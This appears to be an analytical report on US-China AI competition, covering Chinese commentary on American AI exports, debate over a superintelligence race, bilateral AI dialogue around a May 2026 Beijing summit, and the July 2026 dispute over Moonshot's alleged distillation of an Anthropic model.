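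Other Chinese writers see the program as part of a larger American campaign. Cai and Wang, whose theory of AI as presidential power was discussed earlier, mention a "Tech Corps" of American specialists who would help developing countries use American systems. They also cite a closed meeting in Tokyo in December 2025, at which the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain discussed how to respond to Chinese AI standards. The July 2026 report from the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics describes a single policy in which Washington frees its own companies to expand while constraining foreign ones through controls, investment reviews and rules for allies.

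Some American advice closely fits the two-track theory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended using infrastructure and standards to "lock in an enduring advantage" over Chinese exporters. It also called for strong chip controls to make it harder for China to "compete in third country markets". CNAS does not speak for the government, but its advice shows that some Americans also make the connection that the Chinese authors draw between controls and exports.

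Yao and Li predict that two camps will form in the long run, a closed one around the United States and another that has to develop AI independently. Their own evidence suggests that the camps would not be fully separate. They describe press reports that Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, placed the chips in Malaysian data centers and rented out the computing power to customers abroad. A country can also buy American chips and run free Chinese models on them, although Washington warned companies about some such uses in May 2025.

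### Encircling the cities from the countryside

Yao and Li write as if only Washington uses state power to spread its AI. Six months earlier, in September 2025, a Renmin University journal published an essay by Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at the Beijing university, urging China to do the same. The newsletter Sinification, which published the essay in English as *China's AI Strategy*, notes that Di has frequent exchanges with officials from the planning agency and the foreign ministry. Those contacts make the essay worth reading closely, but they don't establish that it is government policy.

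Di thinks Americans pursue AI the way a Daoist adept pursues immortality, hoping that one general model will suddenly become godlike and win the contest with China. In Di's view, Chinese companies are more like craftsmen who improve mines, ports, hospitals and factories one at a time and charge for the work. In September 2025, before another year of very fast progress, Di doubted that a model would ever become godlike and expected the American AI bubble to burst by 2030.

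"Encircling the cities from the countryside" was Mao Zedong's strategy in the Chinese civil war. The Communists were too weak to take the cities at first, so they built up their strength in rural areas and closed in from there. Di applies the phrase to open models. In this analogy, American companies keep their best models closed in the hope of a monopoly, while Chinese companies give theirs away to win over other countries and developers. China can therefore build a base of users elsewhere before it has to beat American companies in their strongest markets.

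Di expects data and cash flow to decide the competition once people have adopted the free models, because a company with more of both can improve its AI faster. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and whoever serves them gets their data and money. Di therefore argues that China should take a "land-grabbing mentality" and use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI products, selling "even at a loss if necessary". The products include self-driving vehicles, household robots, surgical systems and even military systems.

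The open models in Di's strategy attract users, but someone who downloads one and runs it on their own computers sends its maker neither data nor money. China would get those only from services it hosts and from machines that need its support, and this profitable part of the strategy works much like the American packages.

Di's proposal and the American program also have similar methods, since both rely on public finance and diplomats to help companies win foreign customers before the rival does. If such support from Washington is hegemonic, it is hard to see why the same support from Beijing would be harmless. Di's "diplomatic pressure" also seems inconsistent with China's official position that developing countries should build AI according to their own conditions. However, Di's plan is only a proposal in an academic journal, while the American program already exists.

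Parts of the essay are careless. Di attributes Chinese strength in algorithms to an inborn ethnic talent for mathematics, with little evidence beyond photographs of Olympiad winners and research teams. But elsewhere Di is frank about China's weaknesses, above all the loss of its best AI researchers to much higher American salaries.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who wrote the introduction to the translation, takes Di's main argument seriously. She thinks third countries may become the decisive battlegrounds and says the grab for land and data is already starting. She also wonders whether Washington's shift from tightening chip controls to spreading American AI might help the Chinese competition it wants to contain. She does not explain how, but more American data centers abroad would presumably give free Chinese models more places to run.

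Arcesati sees less of a contrast between the United States and China than Di does. She agrees that a "messianic" pursuit of superintelligence has come to dominate in the United States, and that China's leaders seem more pragmatic so far. But she finds Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic". She also thinks China may have its own AI bubble, in an economy built to tolerate waste and falling profits.

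### Three contests under one name

Di has a section on how to win the AI competition with the United States, so the idea of a contest is not purely American. Whether China is in a race depends on what the race is for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military contest, in which a country guards its best systems, from an economic one that resembles a race to secure oil. The Chinese material fits a slightly different division into a race to superintelligence, competition for foreign markets and a drive for self-reliance.

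China is competing for markets. Its companies offer open models, cloud services and equipment to the same countries that Washington is courting, and Di wants the state to push harder. The Trump administration also sees the race mostly as a competition for markets. David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

Self-reliance is different because a country can achieve it without overtaking anyone. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications. Di describes the chip conflict in Mao's military terms, as a Chinese retreat that has become a stalemate and should turn into a counterattack within five years. American controls are one obvious reason China seeks self-reliance, and it would have a strong motive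 to continue even if Americans did not talk about a race.

The serious dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" loosely, for AI in general. Researchers usually expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to come first. An AGI would match people at most intellectual tasks and might help build its successor.

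### Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the view that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. In a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

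*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter to explain why some people think the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. On this view, AI would speed up AI research, and beyond some point the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he calls the claim that Beijing is already racing toward it a "fiction".

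In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke presented evidence that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods probably would not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target. It wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the race to AGI was real, but that it was between American companies, which used China to justify it. They accepted that the two countries would remain rivals in AI, but argued that there was more room to cooperate on its risks than Americans assumed.

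In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with a paper on how the American technology industry had used the story. Co-author Yi-Ling Liu drew on the paper for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing had warned in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead.

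This is good evidence that companies profit from talk of a race, though their claims about one may still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument weakens the case for Biden's chip controls more than the case for Trump's export program, because selling American AI makes commercial sense whether or not China wants superintelligence. Liu says the Biden administration worried about China reaching AGI first and built its controls partly on that fear. Under Trump, several senior advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near, and Sriram Krishnan of the White House called it "a distraction".

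But Trump's officials have not abandoned the more dangerous kind of race. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend). *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces that narrative largely to officials and commentators treating AI as a matter of national security. Hegseth's remark shows that this view can lead officials to put speed ahead of alignment.

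### The evidence that China may be racing

China's government has published ambitions that sound like a race. In a 2017 plan, it set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Liu says American fears of losing the race began with that plan. China's AI+ plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI. But in the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That statement is newer than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article and counts somewhat against it. Liu considers the wording cautious. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the planners may have meant something less dramatic.

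Chinese companies are more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming at superintelligence. Liu replies that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what Western ones do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, so its funding is weak evidence of what a company of Alibaba's size can spend.

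Low spending may also reflect China's limited resources more than its intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power, since they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths better. If limited resources are the main reason for China's restraint, it could end once the country has enough good chips. The drive for self-reliance could then make a race to superintelligence possible, regardless of Beijing's current intentions.

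Liu's best evidence that China is not racing toward AGI is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which she considers necessary for any serious state-led AGI project. Such a move would be hard to hide completely. But her argument assumes that the way to AGI is to train ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, is skeptical of that method. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that a true AGI has to act in the physical world. A Chinese project based on that view might look like an investment in robotics.

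Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called for an all-out American effort, did not describe China as already racing at full speed. Amadori and colleagues quote him discussing what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China did not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They also noted that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls did not look like consistent racing.

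Judging by the public record, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing has no crash program to build superintelligence. The record contains much less evidence about what Chinese companies would do with more chips, and it cannot rule out secret work. It gives no support to the broader claim, which he does not make, that Americans are only imagining the competition over AI.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that if the American story of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, and both countries would then have less time and less willingness to cooperate on keeping such systems under control. There was a small sign of this in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference there when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's first line, on the race for "global dominance", made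 things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

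## China's interest in AI talks before and at the May 2026 Beijing summit

Chinese advocates of AI safety had one official precedent. In San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments never held a second round of talks. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), the dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to the White House. However, Biden also held no second round in the eight months he remained in office after Geneva.

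Some Americans remember the Geneva meeting as a failure. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

Whether Beijing still seemed to want AI talks after January 2025 depends on which speakers are counted. Serving officials speak for the government. Retired officials and state-backed bodies that conduct unofficial diplomacy are semi-official, since they usually know what the government will tolerate. University scholars count as private, although most of their universities are state-owned.

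### Fu Ying's argument

Fu Ying made the fullest early case for cooperation, at a side event of the Paris AI summit on February 10, 2025. She is a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), so her remarks were semi-official. The two versions of her remarks are CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and Fu's essay *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), dated eleven days after the event.

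Fu said that people in China worry about AI safety on two levels: the harm that today's applications can do in fields such as finance and health care, and the danger of more advanced AI in the future. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in Beijing in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity, but that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She said that technology had since advanced rapidly while relations had deteriorated, and she blamed American efforts to block China's progress for "poisoning the atmosphere". She therefore added geopolitical interference as a third level of concern.

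Fu's claim that rivalry makes AI more dangerous is reasonable, because governments that fear each other will share less about accidents and take more risks to stay ahead. Her account of what caused the rivalry is one-sided, since she names nothing that China has done to worsen relations. It is also convenient for Beijing, because if blocking Chinese technology makes AI less safe, Chinese diplomats can use a safety dialogue to ask for the chip controls to be lifted as a safety measure.

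Fu also argued that American companies led in frontier models and China led in applying AI to the physical economy, and that combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI. She did not explain how this would make AI safer. Combining American capital with Chinese manufacturing would speed up AI development, which could make AI harder to control.

The two versions differ on one important point. In the CISS version, Fu says that China pays close attention to discussions of "AGI risks", while the essay refers to the risks of "generative AI", a much less alarming subject that includes deepfakes and unreliable chatbots. An editor may have expanded "AGI" incorrectly.

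Fu proposed no forum or agenda for official talks and conceded that few people saw much promise in cooperation. She later urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China.

### Serving officials before the summit

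Serving officials were more reserved, and Washington gave them little encouragement. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to control their citizens. Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry answered that China took AI safety seriously and opposed drawing ideological lines (Global Times, *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences*, 2025). He was defending China's record more than inviting Washington to talk.

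In the known official statements of the next eight months, no Chinese official asked Washington to resume the AI dialogue. Officials spoke often about AI governance, but they addressed all countries. Li Qiang did so in Shanghai in July, and Ma (2025) did so in September, when he welcomed the UN's new dialogue on AI governance in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. Beijing may have raised bilateral talks in private. It had good reason not to do so publicly during a tariff war, when Washington might have refused.

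China's top leadership first signaled interest in AI cooperation on October 30, 2025, when Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea. Xi said the two countries had "good potential" to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, according to the foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). He also said the responsible departments should talk more.

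Xi's remark carries more authority than any other Chinese official's, but he mentioned AI only as one item in a list and did not refer to its risks. The Chinese readout records no reply from Trump about AI. The two presidents agreed to cooperate more in "economic, trade, energy and other fields", a list that does not name AI. Scholars at Fudan University later wrote that both sides had committed at Busan to more cooperation on AI, but the Chinese readout records no such commitment. The presidents were also settling a trade dispute that day, so Xi's remark does not show what Beijing wanted when relations were at their worst.

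At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called more directly for the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. Given his position, the request was semi-official at most.

### Unofficial dialogues

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II dialogues, continued throughout. In these meetings, scholars, executives and retired officials discuss topics that their governments refuse to discuss or have not yet taken up.

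The meeting with the strongest government connections took place by video on February 28, 2025. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which conducts unofficial diplomacy, sent a delegation that included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, led the Americans. *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025), CPIFA's semi-official account, records little beyond agreement that AI governance was important and that the two sides should keep talking.

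The other known meetings were private:

- On April 3, 2025, the day after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment held an online dialogue on cooperation and competition in AI and on its spread in developing countries, CISS (2025) reported.
- On November 15 and 16, 2025, more than 30 people met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution began in 2019. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes work on ranking AI risks, on what each side means by "loss of control", and on the Lima agreement about nuclear weapons. The participants also rehearsed a threat from non-state actors and a case of AI systems behaving inconsistently.
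- In mid-December 2025 a dialogue in Beijing dealt with the effects of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supported it.
- On April 30, 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua joined American scholars on Capitol Hill to warn of existential risk from AI, at an event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders and described in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

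The Dubai agenda is the most informative, because people who only wanted to complain about chip controls would not spend two days comparing definitions of loss of control. Beijing also let a former ambassador and its leading university attend such meetings, though it could have stopped them. But a government gives up almost nothing by letting scholars talk. There is plenty of evidence that scholars and retired officials wanted risk talks during the bad months of 2025, but very little that serving officials did.

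### What the two governments agreed in Beijing

Chinese officials remained critical in public until shortly before the summit. On April 24, 2026, Guo Jiakun called American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On May 7, after The Wall Street Journal named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the likely American lead for AI talks, a Reuters reporter asked the foreign ministry's Lin Jian who would lead for China. Lin had "no information to offer" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*, 2026). Scholars at Fudan University took the ministry's restraint as a sign that AI was a key item for both diplomatic teams, but a refusal to answer is weak evidence for that.

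China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the period's clearest official request for AI talks in an interview that Newsweek published on May 12. Xie called it "only natural" that the two countries competed in AI, but said they should "check brakes before setting off", CGTN (2026) reported. He hoped Washington would work with China to "enhance dialogue, manage competition, and conduct cooperation". In the same answer he rejected "technological enclosure" and an AI "iron curtain", so his request also covered the export controls.

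Xi and Trump met two days later. AI does not appear in the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi announced the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which he defined as cooperation first, competition within limits, manageable differences and lasting peace. He then listed the economy and trade, health, agriculture, tourism, people-to-people ties and law enforcement as fields for more exchange. His list in Busan had included AI.

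Foreign Minister Wang Yi also left it out the next day in a long account of the results, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). When a Japanese reporter asked Guo that day what the leaders had achieved on AI, he said that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He had used nearly the same words in July 2025 to avoid commenting on America's AI Action Plan. Another reporter asked whether the leaders had discussed semiconductor controls, and Guo said only that China had often made its position clear, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026).

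American officials said much more in public about AI talks than Chinese officials did. Bessent told CNBC on May 14 that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said on the way home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

On May 19, in reply to a question from the state broadcaster CCTV, Guo confirmed that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He gave no date or agenda and did not name a head of delegation. The word "launch" suggests a new dialogue, although the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

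Beijing has not explained the five-day delay. The two sides may not have settled the wording, or Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse Bessent's version of events. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent had said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

### Fudan's reading: bottom lines before breakthroughs

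On May 25, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published the most detailed Chinese analysis of the summit, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In it, three research assistants argue that the summit's value for AI lay in a "shared strategic understanding on bottom lines" and in keeping a dialogue going, and that nobody should have expected an immediate breakthrough. In Chinese diplomatic usage, a bottom line is a limit that a government will not let others cross.

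They do not list the bottom lines. One might be human control over nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi had already agreed on that. Another might be keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. Bessent had named that goal, and the Fudan analysts call it a shared national security interest, but Guo had not mentioned it. According to the public record, the two leaders agreed to talk, and those talks might later produce the shared understanding.

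The Fudan analysts are more convincing when they say that communication is useful even before it produces agreements. Just before the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gave a good example, in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the malfunction for a deliberate attack. A working channel could prevent that mistake even if the two governments agreed on nothing else.

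*China-US launch AI dialogue* summarizes more specific proposals from several Chinese scholars. Xiao thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred technical exchanges on testing models, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the Lima agreement to Britain, France and Russia and to add operating details. He thought the two sides would have to agree on red lines for using AI in nuclear command systems because a total ban was unrealistic. Analysts at CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the danger was growing.

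Chips remained the hardest subject. The Fudan analysts call them the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI dialogue. During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The terms were unattractive because the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. Nvidia had delivered none by the time the Fudan analysts wrote. They thought accepting the terms could amount to recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules.

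### How the press and the ministry used the agreement

The first press coverage was friendly. On June 1, Zhu (2026) told *China Daily*'s foreign readers in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that experts saw AI as a possible area of cooperation and wanted quick action on its risks. Four days later, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, Xinhua reported in *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

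People's Daily Online (2026) published a sharper article on June 25. It wrote that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue, but that "despite this consensus" some American institutions, technology companies and politicians had smeared China's AI industry and erected barriers to cooperation. Its main example was a campaign that the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. According to the article, the American group Build American AI hired a marketing firm to have influencers praise American AI and portray Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and young people. People's Daily Online also complained about Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had illegally obtained its data, and about a bill in Congress to restrict research cooperation with China.

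Four Chinese experts offered explanations. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said lobbyists used such campaigns to push Washington toward tougher sanctions and to protect American firms' market share. Li Yan of CICIR argued that it was hard to win public support for direct bans on exchange, so some Americans had turned to presenting Chinese AI as a security threat.

If Lorenz's reporting is right, the complaint about paid influencers is fair. But it does not show that Americans had disregarded the consensus, because Lorenz exposed the campaign in early May, before Trump reached Beijing. The presidents had agreed to hold talks, and the published agreement does not oblige companies or members of Congress to stop criticizing Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry had read the Geneva trade truce too broadly in much the same way in May 2025. The article also gives no evidence against Anthropic's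 accusation, which became part of the July dispute over distillation.

The article has less authority than its name suggests, because it appeared on the website of the *People's Daily* and much of its argument comes from scholars. It does not criticize Trump. Its second half calls for more cooperation under the formula that he and Xi had adopted, and Chen Qi of Tsinghua suggests starting in "non-sensitive areas". This let the editors attack American critics of Chinese AI without challenging the presidents' agreement. But they included one warning in the older vocabulary, that digital dividends "should not become digital hegemony".

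The foreign ministry was warmer a month later. On July 24, a reporter asked spokesperson Lin Jian about Trump's remark that he and Xi would discuss AI during Xi's coming visit to the United States. Lin did not confirm the agenda but said China was ready to "deliver on the important common understandings" between the presidents on AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2026*, 2026), and he repeated this a few minutes later. A new American tariff of 12.5 percent on Chinese goods took effect the same day, and Lin opposed it in two sentences without threatening retaliation. The Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) carried his AI answer without commentary, which was restrained for that paper.

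### Shared risk, chips or status

China's interest in AI talks has two main explanations. Its leaders may really fear what advanced AI could do, or they may value talks as a way to loosen US chip controls and be treated as America's equal.

The best evidence of Chinese concern about AI comes from texts written for Chinese readers rather than Americans. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, chosen to show how each country presents its priorities to audiences at home. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the strongest overlap included everyday problems such as transparency and reliability. Their study shows that China worried about AI before Trump returned to office, but it is weaker evidence that China feared catastrophes.

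Chinese work on extreme risks has grown since then. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for such risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. Singer had been critical of China's priorities at Geneva, but in May 2026 he concluded that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". Xi's own warning about loss of control in July 2026 also suggests this.

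American hawks see the same record as evidence that Beijing uses talks to delay technological decoupling and buy time to catch up, according to Fudan University's pre-summit analysis. The Fudan scholars' own forecast gives this view some support, since they expected the dialogue to lean toward trade, including export controls. Reuters reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were by then coordinating AI issues. If Chinese diplomats judge American sincerity by US policy on chips, talks about dangerous models could easily turn into talks about Nvidia's exports.

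Still, China's desire for chips does not explain the events of 2026 well. Beijing agreed to the dialogue without any public promise that Washington would ease its chip export controls, and Guo addressed AI and chips separately in his answers. China was also hesitating over the H200 purchases that Washington had just approved, which a government desperate for any easing of the controls would have welcomed. It may have been holding out for better chips on better terms, but nothing in the public record shows that it made them a condition for talks.

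A desire for equal status better explains China's interest in the talks. Guo's announcement began by calling China and the United States the "two leading AI powers". The Fudan University analysts claimed that Washington had now publicly accepted China as a peer "capable of standing on equal footing", although Bessent had said that same week that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". The analysts were also uneasy about Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them around the world. Their colleague Cai Cuihong insisted on reciprocity and said that China would not be "folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington alone had defined.

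Beijing could want equal treatment and also fear AI's risks. A government that takes those risks seriously has good reason to refuse safety rules written by its main rival, especially if that rival could use them to inspect its models or slow its companies. Bessent's claim that China agreed to talks because it was behind doesn't rule out fear either. A country that is behind might want talks to slow the leader down, or because the leader has just built a model that can break into its banks. The scholars were probably sincerely concerned about risk by 2025, as were at least some officials by mid-2026, and Beijing also wanted the standing that talks with Washington would bring.

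Singer's account of Geneva suggests that one practical test is whether China sends engineers or diplomats. Bessent had said talks could start within four to eight weeks of the summit. By July 24 that period had passed, and Bloomberg was reporting that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had gone to Washington partly to learn what the AI working group would discuss, so that Beijing could choose its team.

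## The July 2026 dispute over model distillation and the charge of AI hegemonism

On July 22, 2026, the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of stealing from an American model through distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry promised to carry out the presidents' AI agreement.

### How distillation works and why it is hard to prove

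To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers introduced the technique in 2015 to turn a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" that costs less to run, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. People have since come to use the term more broadly. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for much of what people now call distillation, because developers use a strong model's answers as raw training material for other models.

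Outsiders can seldom prove that a company has distilled someone else's model. The original model's owner can see which accounts ask a suspicious number of questions, but not what customers do with the answers, and customers can hide their identity behind intermediaries. The accused developer knows what went into the training but rarely publishes it. Everyone else has only the finished model to examine. If it writes like Anthropic's Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, or on web pages where other people had posted them. Open weights don't settle the question either, because they don't show which texts were used in training.

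A company that builds directly on another company's weights is easier to catch. In March 2026 the maker of the American coding tool Cursor launched its model Composer 2 and promoted it with a report on "how we trained it". Outside developers noticed the label "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the data the model sent back, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that the company had started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

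### The accusations against Moonshot

American complaints about Chinese distillation began well before Kimi K3. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected distillation, although they compete with one another.

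The White House made its own accusation on April 23, in a memorandum by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation campaigns based mainly in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

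Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The company said the model outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and promised to publish the weights on July 27 (Quartz, 2026). The release set off a selloff in American technology shares. On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026).

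Kratsios wrote that "legitimate" distillation played a vital role in open innovation, but that it was unacceptable when it was large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing proprietary technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that engaged in the unacceptable kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would effectively cut Americans off from its models unless they had a license.

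China's commerce ministry responded on July 27, the day Moonshot had chosen to publish the weights. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short introduction, describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about K3. The ministry defended "relevant Chinese companies" in general without naming Moonshot or K3, so its claims have to be true of more than one model.

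### Release dates and leading models

The ministry first claims that Washington "turns a blind eye" to how close together Chinese and American companies release their models. The ministry does not spell out the argument, but Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had done so four days earlier. Xian wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

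Xian's count starts too late, because Fable 5 was available for part of June. Western researchers were already complaining about its restrictions by June 12, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic had designed them to keep Chinese AI laboratories out. Anthropic then suspended the model worldwide, as Shen (2026) reported on June 23 in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. K3 was released almost five weeks after Constantin's article.

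Even five weeks is too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer can train most of a model on other material and add the teacher's answers in the last stage, which takes much less time. The dates therefore count against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution. They also have no bearing on distillation of earlier American models, which is what Anthropic's figures from February cover. The Fudan center made a similar argument in May, noting that DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could hardly have distilled a model that came out that day, but it could have distilled the previous one.

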